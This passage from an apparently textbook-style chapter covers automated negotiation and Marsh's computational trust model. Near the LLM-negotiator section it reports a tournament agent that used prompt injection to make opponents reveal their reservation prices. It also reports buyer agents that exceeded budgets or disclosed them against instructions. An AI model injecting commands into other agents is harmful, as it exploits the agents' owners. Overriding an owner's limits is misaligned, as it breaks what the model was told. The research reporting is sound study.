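| neither | both | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| both | neither | 0 | 6 | 0 |

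The postmen walk a total of 6 miles in every case, so a designer who cared only about total distance would have no reason to prefer one row. The postmen themselves do have reasons to prefer one row over another, and they need a way to choose.

### Concessions and Zeuthen's rule

Software agents can negotiate using the monotonic concession protocol. In each round, both agents make an offer at the same time. They reach an agreement when one agent's offer gives the other at least as much as the other asked for. Otherwise, in the next round each agent must either repeat its offer or concede by offering the other more. If neither concedes in a round, the negotiation fails.

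These rules do not determine who should concede. For that, Rosenschein and Zlotkin turned to the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen, who had studied wage bargaining in 1930. Suppose A's current offer would give A 10 and B 2, while B's offer would give A 4 and B 8. Failure gives both of them 0. A can have 4 for certain by accepting B's offer. If A insists on its own offer and the chance of failure is p, it gets 10(1 − p) on average, which is more than 4 as long as p is below 0.6. The highest chance of failure that an agent can tolerate is therefore

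risk = (gain from own offer − gain from the other's offer) / gain from own offer.

For A this is (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6, and for B it is (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. Under Zeuthen's rule the agent with the lower figure concedes, so A has to make B a better offer. A should concede just enough that B then has the lower figure.

Under this rule, the agent whose offer has the smaller product of the two gains always concedes. A's risk is lower than B's because A would keep 4/10 of its demand by giving in, which is more than the 2/8 of its own demand that B would keep. Multiplying both sides of 4/10 > 2/8 by 10 and by 8 gives 4 × 8 > 10 × 2. These are the products for B's offer (32) and A's offer (20), so A concedes.

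Suppose there are only two other acceptable deals. One gives A 8 and B 5, and the other gives A 6 and B 7. A now offers the first, with a product of 40. B's risk falls to (8 − 5)/8 = 0.375 and A's to (8 − 4)/8 = 0.5, so B concedes and offers the second, with a product of 42. The risks are now 0.25 for A and about 0.29 for B, so A concedes again. It can only do so by accepting B's offer, which is the deal with the highest product. John Nash had proposed the same solution in 1950 on different grounds, and John Harsanyi pointed out the connection with Zeuthen in 1956.

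The two postmen tie if each asks for the short trip to the church, because both then have a risk of (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. Each would rather wait for the other to concede, but if both wait, they lose the deal. Rosenschein and Zlotkin therefore have them toss a coin to decide who concedes.

### Criteria for a good protocol

Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagined engineers from IBM, Apple, Toshiba and Sony meeting to choose the rules for their companies' agents. They did not want to make the choice for them. They wanted to show what each protocol would achieve, and they used five criteria:

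- Efficiency: no other agreement would be better for one agent without being worse for another.
- Stability: no agent gains by departing from the strategy that the designers expect.
- Simplicity: agents need little computation and few messages.
- Distribution: no central program makes the decision.
- Symmetry: no agent has a special role.

Design goals for negotiation can conflict. One engineer may accept slightly worse agreements if agents reach them quickly, while another may care most that nobody can manipulate the process.

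Rosenschein and Zlotkin illustrated the criteria with a telephone that asks three carriers for bids on every long-distance call. Suppose the carriers can profitably charge as little as 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute. If the lowest bidder wins and is paid its own bid, the cheapest carrier has a reason to ask for more than 18 cents. It might guess that the next bid will be 22 cents, ask for 21, and lose the call to the carrier that bids 20. This rule is neither stable nor efficient, and it encourages companies to spend money on predicting one another's bids. Under the second-price rule described earlier for auctions, the cheapest carrier has no reason to bid anything but 18 cents, although the caller pays 20.

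### Lies about tasks

To use Zeuthen's rule, an agent has to know what each offer is worth to the other side. Postmen can work this out if they can see the letters in each other's sacks. If they can't, they first have to tell each other which letters they hold, and either may lie. Similarly, a program that arranges meetings could invent an appointment to get a time its owner prefers.

An agent can sometimes benefit from hiding a letter. Suppose agents A and B deliver letters from a post office on a ring road 8 miles long. B has a letter for the house exactly opposite, 4 miles away. A has one letter for a house 1 mile away clockwise and another for a house 3 miles away anticlockwise. Working alone, each would walk 8 miles to deliver their letters and return. If both are honest about their letters, they toss a coin and the loser walks the whole ring with all three, so each expects to walk 4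 miles.

Now suppose A hides the letter for the nearby house. A appears to have only a 6-mile trip, so it cannot reasonably accept any deal that sends it on the 8-mile trip to the far side of the ring. The only efficient deal left is for B to deliver both declared letters. B walks 8 miles, as it would have done alone, while A secretly delivers the hidden letter and walks only 2.

An agent can also gain by inventing a letter. In the farm and church example, suppose A claims to have another letter for a harbour 4 miles east, beyond the church. B will not accept the 8-mile harbour trip because B would walk only 6 miles alone. B therefore gets the farm, and A gets the church and the imaginary harbour. A walks 2 miles instead of the 3 it could expect from an honest coin toss.

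Both tricks work because the postmen can divide the letters in only a few ways. Rosenschein and Zlotkin removed this weakness by letting agents agree on a weighted lottery in which one of them does everything. The agents set the odds to maximize the product of their expected gains. On the ring road, if A claims to have only a 6-mile trip, it has a 3/8 chance of having to walk the ring. But A still has to make the 2-mile trip when B walks the ring, so it walks 4.25 miles on average, compared with 4 if it is honest. With the invented letter, A appears to have 12 miles of work and gets a 3/4 chance of doing everything. Doing everything really takes 6 miles, so A walks 4.5 miles on average, compared with 3 if it is honest. A also risks being caught, because B will ask for the invented letter if B loses the lottery.

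A more careful liar can invent a task that it can produce on demand, which Rosenschein and Zlotkin called a "decoy". For instance, it can write a note to the resident of a house. Suppose A claims to have a letter for a house that it passes anyway. The letter adds nothing to A's own route, but it may add 2 miles to a route that serves both agents' customers. A then appears unsuited to making all the deliveries, and the odds move in its favour.

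Whether such lies can pay depends on how costs combine. Rosenschein and Zlotkin distinguished three classes of task:

- In a subadditive domain, doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately. The postmen's domain belongs here because they return to the post office. Without the return journey, two 1-mile deliveries in opposite directions would cost 1 mile each apart but 3 miles together.
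- In a concave domain, an extra task never adds more to a large set of tasks than to a smaller set that the large one contains. One example is two agents that query the same database and can share part of a search. The decoy letter breaks this condition, since it adds nothing to A's short route and 2 miles to the longer one.
- In a modular domain, the cost of two sets together is the sum of their costs minus the cost of the tasks they share. Sending faxes is an example if the only expense is connecting to each destination.

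Every modular domain is also concave, and every concave domain is subadditive. The table lists the lies that can benefit the agent that tells them, assuming that the agents always choose the deal with the highest product of their gains.

| Form of agreement | Subadditive (postmen) | Concave (database) | Modular (fax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed division of tasks | hiding, inventing, decoys | hiding, inventing, decoys | hiding |
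| Lottery over who does which share | hiding, decoys; inventing unless a high penalty deters it | hiding | hiding |
| Lottery in which one agent does everything | decoys; inventing unless a high penalty deters it | none | none |

Designers who know that their agents face a concave or modular domain can therefore choose the last row and remove any reason to lie about tasks. This strong result covers only a narrow range of encounters. It would not apply to postmen who can each carry only twenty letters, because there might be too many letters for either to carry alone. It also does not apply when one agent's actions can undo another's, as when two robots want the same two blocks stacked in opposite orders. Rosenschein and Zlotkin reported that lies are harder to prevent in such negotiations.

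The results also cover only what agents declare about their work before they agree, and the theory assumes that they then carry out the agreement. Suppose A agrees to deliver one of B's letters to a house off A's route, and B agrees to deliver one of A's in return. Once B has made its delivery, A can avoid the detour by throwing B's letter away, even if the protocol made A honest about which letters it had. Designers therefore have to add safeguards such as penalties, exchange in stages, or an estimate of whether the partner will keep the agreement. Later researchers also let an agent's trust in its partner affect the terms it asks for.

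### ADEPT, a working system

In *Using Intelligent Agents to Manage Business Processes* (1996), Jennings, Faratin and colleagues objected that existing research left out much of how businesses negotiate. Theorists assumed that agents were perfectly rational and could rank every alternative. Practical systems such as the Contract Net did not let bidders make counter-offers or change the terms, but the researchers' own system, ADEPT, allowed both.

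One application of agent negotiation was the process British Telecommunications (BT) used to prepare a price quotation for a customer who wanted a network. Agents represented the sales department, the customer service division, the design division, the surveyors, the legal department and outside firms that checked customers' credit and identity. An agent could not order an agent in another department to do something, so it had to negotiate a service agreement with it.

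For example, when the customer service agent needs someone to check customers, it asks which agents can do this, and three reply. It sends all three a proposal at once, and each may accept it, reject it or return a changed version. The exchange continues until the customer service agent reaches an agreement or all three have withdrawn. If several offers are acceptable, it takes the one closest to its preferred terms.

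The agents can change how they bargain. An agent with plenty of time or many possible suppliers may make one offer and keep repeating it. An agent that needs a scarce service may instead concede when the other side concedes and stand firm when the other side does. The surveyors' agent works under the design division's agent, so it can bargain over a request from that agent but cannot refuse it outright.

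The resulting agreements resemble commercial contracts. In one, the design division's agent agrees to cost and design networks on request between 9:00 and 18:00. It can take at most 320 minutes over each and accepts up to 35 requests. The price is 35 per costing, and the penalty is 30 per violation. If a service is running late, the agent can reschedule it, renegotiate the agreement or end it.

The penalty shows that Jennings and colleagues allowed for agents breaking their agreements, but it deters a violation only if breaking the agreement would save the agent less than 30. The published account describes a demonstration and gives no figures on whether ADEPT saved BT time or money. The researchers simplified BT's real process, which had 38 tasks and 9 decision points. They also designed all the agents themselves, including those that stood for outside firms, so the demonstration did not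 show how ADEPT would cope with a competitor's program designed to exploit it.

### Language models as negotiators

Agents built on language models usually negotiate in ordinary sentences, without rules that limit what they may offer. Their owners control them mainly through written instructions, called a prompt. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) used a tournament modelled on Axelrod's to test how much the prompt matters. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts. Every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so only the prompts differed.

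The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over the sale of a chair, a tenancy or a job offer. In the chair sale, one side could gain only at the other's expense, while in the other two both sides could gain by conceding on one issue in return for another. The researchers used a second model, GPT-4.5, to score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance.

Warm agents reached agreement more often than cold agents and earned more points over all the tenancy and job negotiations, including those that failed. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant agents earned more. Zeuthen's formula describes the same trade-off, in which an agent that asks for less runs a smaller risk of getting nothing.

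This does not establish that adding warm words to a prompt improves its results, because the participants chose their own instructions and warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in other ways. Every opponent was a copy of GPT-4o-mini, and other models may respond differently. Some evidence suggests that people react similarly to these agents. In a separate part of the study, 259 people completed 1,550 negotiations with the agents, and their ratings of the experience correlated with other agents' ratings at 0.54.

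The agent that claimed the most value for itself relied on prompt injection, which means hiding commands in a message so that the other model treats them as instructions. The commands led opponents to reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever an opponent then offered the agent worse terms than it had revealed it would accept, the agent asked, "How am I supposed to do that?" Its opponents' ratings put it in the bottom 4 per cent of all agents. Rosenschein and Zlotkin's theory does not cover this tactic, because the postmen in it can lie about their own letters but cannot make each other reveal theirs.

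The agent with the best combined results was prompted to reason through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before it started negotiating, and to keep this reasoning from its opponent. It reached agreement in 81 per cent of its negotiations, and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for how its opponents rated it.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, varied the model instead of the prompt. Nine models took turns as buyer and seller of real products, from electronic devices to cars and property. The buyer had a budget, and only the seller had an estimate of the wholesale cost. The researchers ran each negotiation at five budgets, from 20 per cent below the wholesale cost to 20 per cent above the retail price, and stopped it after 30 rounds.

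OpenAI's o3 won the largest discounts as a buyer and gave the smallest as a seller. However, it closed relatively few sales, and GPT-4.1 made the most profit as a seller, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5. To estimate what a weak agent costs its owner, the researchers compared 39 negotiations that several pairs of models had all completed. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer obtained an average discount of 6.1 per cent. When GPT-3.5 replaced it as the seller, the discount rose to 17.4 per cent and the seller received 14 per cent less. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer instead, it paid about 2 per cent more. The average sale in this comparison was about 1.4 million dollars, so the money figures mostly reflect expensive property and are a poor guide to everyday shopping.

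Some agents also broke their owners' instructions. Buyers that ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded their budget in 11.8 per cent of cases, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. In other cases the buyer stayed within its budget but paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller asked for the budget and the buyer revealed it, although its prompt told it not to unless necessary. The seller then raised its price towards that figure. Buyers with a large budget also tended to accept the first price they could afford, and their average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller than with a low budget.

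Such breaches were rare among the stronger models, and a designer can prevent them with a simple check outside the model that blocks any payment above the limit. The difference in bargaining strength is harder to remove. Larger models in the Qwen family got better terms from smaller ones, and a better model helps its owner only until the other side gets one too.

de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, compared language models with programs designed specifically for negotiation. In their simulated freight market, shippers and carriers bargain over the price of a shipment. The rules resemble the monotonic concession protocol. A carrier may never raise its price during a negotiation and a shipper may never lower its offer. The software rejects any offer that breaks this rule or goes beyond the agent's limit, and an agent that fails to make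 a valid offer forfeits.

Every shipper negotiates with every carrier at the same time, and each agent has six turns. A matching procedure then uses the agreed prices to decide who trades with whom. Shippers prefer the cheapest carriers and carriers prefer the shippers that pay most, so an agent can agree on a price and still have no one to trade with.

The researchers tested nine language models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each model competed against three specialised programs: one that followed simple rules, one that calculated the expected value of possible offers, and one that had learned to imitate a stronger negotiator. The language models did significantly worse than the last two programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. Against the rule-based program, they lost 10 comparisons and won 4, and 4 were undecided.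 Two of the wins came from models that often forfeited, which scored zero, while the rule-based program lost an average of about 61 dollars per negotiation.

The best language model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, earned the highest average profit of any shipper, 1,264 dollars against 1,163 for the simple rules, but the difference was not statistically significant. A DeepSeek model of similar size won business only 2.5 per cent of the time, because it was too slow on the researchers' single workstation to answer within 90 seconds. The experiment shows that a language model with tens of billions of parameters can lose to a much simpler program at choosing a sequence of prices. It did not include any of the most capable models of 2026, so this result may not apply to them.

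One of the specialised programs had learned by trial and error in isolated negotiations with a single partner. As a carrier, it won business 62 per cent of the time when the market was balanced, but only 16 per cent when shippers were scarce. In training, no rival could take a customer after the two sides had agreed on a price. Vaccaro and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues also tested their agents in isolated pairs, so their rankings of the agents may change in a market where the other side can go elsewhere.

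## Marsh's model of trust

Two agents can use negotiation rules to agree on what they promise each other, but each must still decide whether the other is worth dealing with. Marsh designed a model for that decision. An agent puts a few numbers about the partner and the task into two short formulas, compares the results, and either cooperates or refuses.

### Origins of the model

Marsh had the idea at the Canon Research Centre in Guildford and developed it at the University of Stirling, where Harold Thimbleby supervised him. Canon Research Europe sponsored the doctorate. He published versions of the model from 1992 and submitted the thesis in April 1994, by which time the formulas had changed considerably. As far as he could tell, he was the first to offer a formalism for trust and propose putting it into a program. In *Trust Systems*, Marsh (2021) says that he founded the field of computational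 trust.

The claim is safer for computer programs than for numerical measures of trust, because Boyle and Bonacich had already put a figure on trust in 1970, using the caution index described earlier. According to Marsh, they defined trust as the difference between how likely a player thinks the opponent is to cooperate and the degree of cooperation that the index implies. The index depends only on the payoffs, so it is the same for every opponent. Marsh's model also compares two numbers, but it accounts for what the agent knows about the partner's competence and how much the task matters.

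Gambetta had described trust as a probability and suggested that people act on it above a threshold. Marsh came across Gambetta's chapter only after his research was under way, and was struck by the similarities to his own work. He noted that Gambetta had not developed the numbers concretely.

Marsh wanted formulas that would lead an agent to act as if it trusted, whatever trust turns out to be. He did not start from a definition of trust, because he thought the model would then have the weaknesses of whichever definition he chose. He also kept to simple arithmetic, so that social scientists could follow the formulas, programmers could use them, and anyone could find the mistakes. He wrote that he would "prefer to be obviously wrong rather than imprecise".

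### Basic, general and situational trust

Marsh distinguishes three kinds of trust:

| Kind | Notation | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Basic trust | Tx | how readily agent x trusts, whoever the partner is |
| General trust | Tx(y) | how far x trusts agent y overall |
| Situational trust | Tx(y, α) | how far x trusts y in situation α |

Basic trust is a disposition that an agent builds up from all its experience, good and bad, and can rely on when it meets a stranger. General trust is trust in a particular partner, whatever the task. Situational trust is trust in a partner for a specific task. For example, Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport, but not to fly the plane.

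Values for all three kinds of trust range from −1 (complete distrust) up to but not including +1 (blind trust). Marsh excluded blind trust because he thought trusting someone involves considering the evidence about them, and a person who trusts blindly has stopped doing so. He kept −1 because people reach complete distrust only by thinking about someone's conduct, but he had doubts about that value too, since one may later meet someone even less trustworthy. Excluding +1 makes little practical difference in a program, because an agent can still have a trust value of 0.9999.

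A value of 0 means no trust, which is different from distrust. An agent may have no trust in a partner because the two have just met, or because a partner it used to trust has let it down. Distrust is a negative value and means that the agent has judged against the partner. Marsh therefore thought that an agent should not assign −1 to somebody at a first meeting. He suggested two thresholds. An agent can call a partner "trusted" above the higher one, "distrusted" below the lower one, and neither in between.

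It is less clear what the numbers measure. In one chapter, Marsh calls them subjective probabilities that the trustee will behave in a trustworthy way. In another, he describes general trust as the probability that the truster will behave as if it trusts the trustee, which is a prediction about the truster's own behavior. Under either description, the numbers cannot be ordinary probabilities, because some of them are negative. Marsh gave a way to convert his scale to Gambetta's, on which his 0 becomes 0.5, but his formulas do not use the converted values.

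Two agents may also mean different things by the same number. One may regard a trust of 0.5 as high and another as average. Marsh considered replacing the numbers with labels, such as "high trust" for values from 0.75 to 0.9. He found that labels hide small differences between partners and that agents could still disagree about what "high" means.

### The two formulas

An agent first calculates its situational trust in the partner:

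situational trust = utility × importance × estimated general trust.

Utility is what the agent stands to gain, on a scale from −1 to +1. Importance is how much the situation matters to the agent at the time, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent's owner can make a task more important by ordering the agent to finish it, without changing the task itself.

Marsh illustrates the difference between utility and importance with a game of dice in Las Vegas. The utility of winning may be enormous, but the game has little importance because a rational player does not expect to win. With loaded dice, playing becomes much more important, although the prize is the same. Importance here works much like the probability of winning, but elsewhere Marsh uses it for urgency or for the need to have a job done well. An agent's designer therefore has to decide which meaning to use.

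Estimated general trust summarises how much the agent has trusted this partner in similar situations. In Marsh's model, an optimist takes the highest of those past trust values, a pessimist takes the lowest, and a "realist" takes the average. The examples below use the average.

The agent then calculates how much situational trust it requires:

cooperation threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + estimated general trust) × importance.

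The agent cooperates if situational trust is higher than the threshold and otherwise refuses. More risk raises the threshold, while a more competent or more trusted partner lowers it. In his papers of 1992 and 1993, Marsh divided the risk by competence alone. He later added trust to competence because he thought an agent's opinion of someone's competence was too shallow a basis on its own. Psychologists had also found that low trust makes cooperation less likely.

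The basic formulas apply to an agent that is free to refuse, knows its partner and does not owe that partner a favour. If the agent owes its partner a favour, or if the two regularly help each other, the agent lowers the threshold by some percentage.

Marsh also considered including how much the partner trusts the agent, since studies had found that trustworthy people are more likely to trust others. He left it out because the agent could learn this only by asking, and a partner with little trust may not answer honestly. The agent would also have to estimate what the partner believes about the agent's trust, then what the partner thinks the agent believes about that, and so on without end.

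### Estimates of competence and risk

How an agent estimates competence depends on how well it knows the partner:

- If the partner has done similar tasks with the agent, the agent averages the competence it saw in them.
- If the agent knows the partner only from other kinds of task, it averages the competence it saw there and multiplies the result by estimated general trust.
- If the partner is a stranger, the agent multiplies its own basic trust by the importance of the task.

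Suppose a friend has shown an average competence of 0.8 when cooking and driving for an agent's owner, and the agent's trust in the friend is 0.6. The agent estimates the friend's competence at moving furniture as 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Discounting skill at unfamiliar tasks is reasonable, but discounting it by trust is odd, because a friend who always keeps promises is not necessarily better at moving furniture.

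The rule for strangers is harder to defend. Marsh reasons that an agent expects a more competent helper when a task matters more, but wanting a competent helper is no evidence that a particular stranger is one. His thesis opens with a motorist whose car has broken down. The motorist will probably accept help from a stranger who arrives in a pick-up truck wearing garage overalls, but would ask a lot of questions first if the man wore jeans and drove an old Volkswagen Beetle. The rule assigns both men the same competence, because it uses only the motorist's disposition and the importance of the repair. Marsh partly makes up for this by letting an agent rely on other evidence, such as membership of a professional body.

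Marsh has no general formula for risk. An agent that knows a situation well can average over the possible outcomes, but one that knows nothing about it must rely on how much it trusts its own judgement in such cases, and will become more cautious if it turns out to be wrong. Marsh admitted that this gave few concrete answers. In 1992 he had suggested a simple estimate of risk, the costs divided by the benefits.

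### A worked case

Suppose the travel program is considering a hotel it has used before. It sets the utility of the booking at 0.8, its importance at 0.5, its trust in the hotel at 0.6, the hotel's competence at 0.7 and the risk at 0.4. Then:

situational trust = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

cooperation threshold = 0.4 ÷ (0.7 + 0.6) × 0.5 ≈ 0.15

The program books the room. If the hotel demands full payment in advance and the program raises its estimate of the risk to 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.35. Situational trust stays at 0.24, so the program refuses. The decision switches from booking to refusing at a risk of about 0.62.

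The program's trust in the hotel is 0.6 in general but only 0.24 in this situation, although it expects a good result. The drop comes from multiplying fractions, which always gives a smaller number. Marsh noticed this and suggested that other operations, such as logarithms, might avoid it. The drop causes no problem when the agent compares situational trust with the threshold, but it means that 0.24 does not indicate a low opinion of the hotel.

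### The furniture removers

Marsh demonstrates the formulas with agents that have to move furniture. Agents Y and Z each have to get one piece to the door, and each piece is too heavy for one agent. Marsh follows Y's decisions in several versions of the story:

| | Z, whom Y trusts | Z, whom Y trusts little | Z, when X is also there | X, a professional stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
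| Importance | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Estimated general trust | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Perceived risk | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Perceived competence | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Situational trust | 0.252 | 0.17 | 0.268 | 0.2 |
| Cooperation threshold | 0.150 | 0.243 | 0.085 | 0.084 |
| Y's decision | cooperate | refuse | willing | willing |

In the first version, Y and Z are friends and have moved furniture together before. Y's situational trust is well above the threshold, so Y cooperates. Marsh then halves the threshold to 0.075 because Y and Z regularly return each other's favours. This makes the decision safer but does not change it.

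In the second version, Y trusts Z only a little, and both have strict orders to move the furniture. Y's situational trust is below the threshold, but refusing would leave both jobs undone. Marsh says the risk and competence are unchanged, although the figures differ from those in the first version. With the earlier figures, the threshold would be about 0.36 and Y would still refuse.

Marsh's answer is a "safety net", an arrangement that lets agents work together despite trusting each other too little. Y and Z could take turns to move each piece a short distance, like the buyer and seller with their instalments. They could also carry both pieces at once, watch each other's progress, negotiate, or rely on the threat that others will shun a cheat. Marsh also notes that neither agent will start if each refuses to help until the other has helped, and that watching Z is futile if Z runs off once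 its own furniture is at the door.

The third version adds X, who has no furniture to move and whom Y has never met. Y now sees less risk in asking Z, because X might step in if something goes wrong. X has a certificate from a professional association, so Y puts X's competence at 0.99. Without the certificate, the rule for strangers would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a threshold of about 0.17, and Y would only just accept X.

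Y is willing to work with either X or Z, and Marsh offers four ways to choose between them. Y can pick the agent with the higher general trust, the higher situational trust, the lower threshold, or the larger gap between situational trust and threshold. All four favour Z, but X's threshold would be slightly lower if Marsh did not again halve Z's for past favours. Marsh prefers not to choose by threshold alone, since he sees trust as essential to cooperation. Comparing the gaps uses the most information but takes longest to calculate.

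X may want payment for helping. To estimate the utility it would lose, X multiplies the average utility of the other things it could be doing by its trust in the agent that asked. It then charges, say, 10 dollars for every 0.1 of utility lost. Marsh includes trust because helping a trusted agent could start a useful relationship, which makes up for some of the loss. That should lower the price for trusted agents, but the formula raises it. If X's other plans have an average utility of 0.8, an agent that X trusts at 0.2 pays 16 dollars and one that it trusts at 0.8 pays 64.

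### Importance cancels out

Importance multiplies both situational trust and the threshold, so in most cases it has no effect on the decision. The agent cooperates when

utility × importance × trust > risk × importance ÷ (competence + trust).

As long as importance is above 0, the agent can divide both sides by it and reach the same decision without it. If competence plus trust is positive, what remains is

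utility × trust × (competence + trust) > risk.

For the hotel in the worked case, the left side is 0.8 × 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.624, so the program's decision changes at a risk of about 0.62. By the same inequality, the program's trust in the hotel has to exceed about 0.44 when the risk is 0.4, and about 0.77 when the risk is 0.9.

In Marsh's second furniture case, the greater importance of the task does not change Y's decision. Raising the importance from 0.5 to 0.85 multiplies both Y's situational trust and its threshold by 1.7. With an importance of 0.5, they would be 0.10 and 0.14, and Y would still refuse because it trusts Z so little. Yet Marsh discusses importance as though it could change the decision, and he points to it when he explains the high threshold in this case. He also asks whether an important task should raise the threshold, because it has to be done well, or lower it, because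 it has to be done at all. He considers both views reasonable and mostly uses the first.

Marsh gave another formula for the view that important tasks should lower the threshold. It divides the risk by the importance instead of multiplying the two, so importance does not cancel out. In the hotel case, an importance of 0.5 gives a threshold of about 0.62, and the program refuses. With an importance of 0.9, situational trust is 0.43 and the threshold is 0.34, so it books. Marsh found it paradoxical that a formula meant to make cooperation easier gives higher thresholds than the original for the same importance. This happens because dividing by a number below 1 gives a larger result. Still, this is the only one of his formulas in which urgency makes an agent more willing to cooperate with a partner it knows.

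Importance also affects the decision when an agent uses it to estimate another agent's competence, as it does for strangers. Suppose an agent has a basic trust of 0.5 and meets a stranger who could help with a task of utility 0.8 and risk 0.3. If the task has an importance of 0.2, situational trust is 0.08 and the threshold is 0.10, so the agent refuses. If the importance is 0.9, situational trust is 0.36 and the threshold is about 0.28, so it cooperates. The agent therefore accepts a stranger's help with an important task but not with a trivial one, which is the reverse of Marsh's preferred view that important tasks call for more trust.

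Marsh's test program seems to have avoided the cancellation differently. The figures Marsh prints from one run match a formula in which risk is costs divided by benefits, multiplied by importance. Importance then counts twice in the threshold but only once in situational trust, so greater importance makes an agent more cautious, as he intended.

Marsh did notice the special case of an importance of 0, which makes both situational trust and the threshold 0. He wrote that the agent would then always cooperate, and left the problem for future work. But his own rule requires situational trust to be higher than the threshold, so the agent would always refuse.

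The result of the shortened condition also depends heavily on the scale for risk. In the hotel example for Coleman's condition, the traveller could gain 20 pounds or lose 80. Marsh's simple estimate from 1992 gives a risk of 80 ÷ 20 = 4. Utility and competence cannot exceed 1 and trust must be below 1, so the left side is always less than 2. The program would therefore refuse the room however much it trusted the hotel, while Coleman's condition accepts any hotel that is more than 80 per cent likely to honour the booking. Coleman's threshold follows from the sums at stake, but in Marsh's model a designer has to choose how to turn those sums into a number for risk, and that choice may decide which partners the agent accepts.

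### Errors with negative numbers

More serious errors appear when an agent distrusts its partner. Suppose the partner has a competence of 0.2 and the agent's trust in it is −0.7. The risk and the importance are both 1, and the utility is 0.5. Then:

situational trust = 0.5 × 1 × (−0.7) = −0.35

cooperation threshold = 1 ÷ (0.2 − 0.7) × 1 = −2

Since −0.35 is higher than the threshold of −2, the agent cooperates at the highest risk with an incompetent partner that it distrusts. If the risk falls to 0.1, the threshold becomes −0.2 and the agent refuses. If the risk stays at 1 but the partner's competence rises to 0.9, the threshold becomes 5 and the agent also refuses. The agent is therefore more willing to cooperate when the task is riskier and the partner less able.

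The error arises whenever distrust is greater than competence, because the agent then divides the risk by a negative number. If distrust and competence are equal, it divides by 0 and gets no threshold. Marsh saw both problems. He worked through the thresholds for a range of values, called the negative ones "clearly nonsensical", and blamed them on his decision to add trust to competence. He also noticed that high risk and low competence can push the threshold above 1, which no situational trust can reach. That error matters less, since an agent should probably refuse in such cases.

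The formula for situational trust also mishandles negative values. Suppose an agent expects a task to harm it, with a utility of −0.8, and its trust in the partner is also −0.8. If the task's importance is 1, multiplying the three values gives a situational trust of +0.64. With a competence of 0.9 and a risk of 0.05, the cooperation threshold is 0.5. Situational trust exceeds the threshold, so the agent cooperates on the harmful task with a partner it strongly distrusts.

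Marsh saw this too, but was less worried by it. Thimbleby had pointed out to him that the positive number could mean that the agent trusts the distrusted partner not to carry out the harmful task. Marsh called this approach Machiavellian and thought it might be useful. This reading makes some sense as a belief about the partner, but Marsh's rule turns any situational trust above the threshold into a decision to cooperate. An agent has no reason to take part in a harmful task just because its partner may fail to complete it.

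The same problem arises when an agent knows another only through a third party. If Z has never met X but knows Y, Marsh suggests that Z multiply Y's trust in X by its own trust in Y. He also states a rule that Z should not trust X more than Y does, or more than Z trusts Y. If Y's trust in X is 0.8 and Z's trust in Y is 0.5, the result is 0.4, which follows the rule. But if both values are −0.5, the result is +0.25, which breaks the rule and means that Z would trust X because Z distrusts Y and Y distrusts X.

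Negative trust can also produce a negative estimate of competence, although Marsh treats competence as 0 or more when he examines the threshold. If a partner has shown an average competence of 0.8 at other tasks and the agent's trust in it is −0.5, the agent estimates its competence at a new task as −0.4. An agent with negative basic trust would likewise give every stranger a negative competence.

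### Proposed remedies

Marsh considered returning to his earlier threshold, which divides the risk by competence alone. With that formula, the threshold for the distrusted partner with a competence of 0.2 is 5, so the agent refuses. However, the change also makes agents stricter with partners they trust. In the worked case, the threshold rises from 0.15 to about 0.29, and the travel program no longer books the room.

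Marsh kept trust in the formula for the rest of the thesis, partly because he thought it did not seriously affect his examples, but it does affect one of them. With the earlier formula, Y's threshold in the first furniture case is also about 0.29, and Y's situational trust is only 0.252, so Y would refuse to help its friend unless it also halved the threshold for past favours. The earlier formula doesn't fully solve the problem with distrusted partners either, because it still gives a negative threshold when the estimate of competence is negative. A designer would have to set a minimum for competence just above 0.

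In a note on situational trust, Marsh mentions the simpler option of refusing whenever utility or trust is negative. This would prevent the double negative and, with the same minimum for competence, the negative threshold. An agent forced to work with a distrusted partner would then always need a safety net, which seems right. Importance would still cancel out for trusted partners, because the rule doesn't change the formulas for them.

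Marsh also considered using a scale from 0 to 1, as Gambetta had, on which products are never negative. But he thought it would make distrust harder to tell apart from low trust and require considerably more sophisticated formulas. Any positive result on his own scale means at least some trust, whereas a small result on a scale from 0 to 1 may mean low trust, distrust, or only that the agent has multiplied several fractions.

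Nathan Griffiths later built a model on Marsh's work that does use this scale. *Supporting Cooperation Through Clans* (Griffiths, 2003) sets complete distrust at 0 and blind trust at 1, and adds a separate measure of the agent's confidence in each estimate. Confidence grows with experience, and trust gradually returns to a default value if the agents do not meet for a long time. The confidence measure serves part of the purpose of Marsh's negative numbers, although Griffiths does not present these changes as a repair of Marsh's model. An agent can give the same low trust to a stranger and to a long-standing but unreliable partner, and record higher confidence for the partner because it has evidence only about the partner.

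The agents in this model can form "clans", groups whose members trust one another and favour one another's requests for help. An agent invited to form a clan first checks its trust in the sender and declines if this is below a fixed threshold. Otherwise it accepts if it wants to form a clan itself, or if the sender's goals are valuable enough to it. Griffiths checks trust and value separately instead of multiplying them, so a large benefit can't make up for low trust, and two negative values can't produce a positive result. The drawback is that the agent applies the same trust threshold to every invitation, whatever is at stake.

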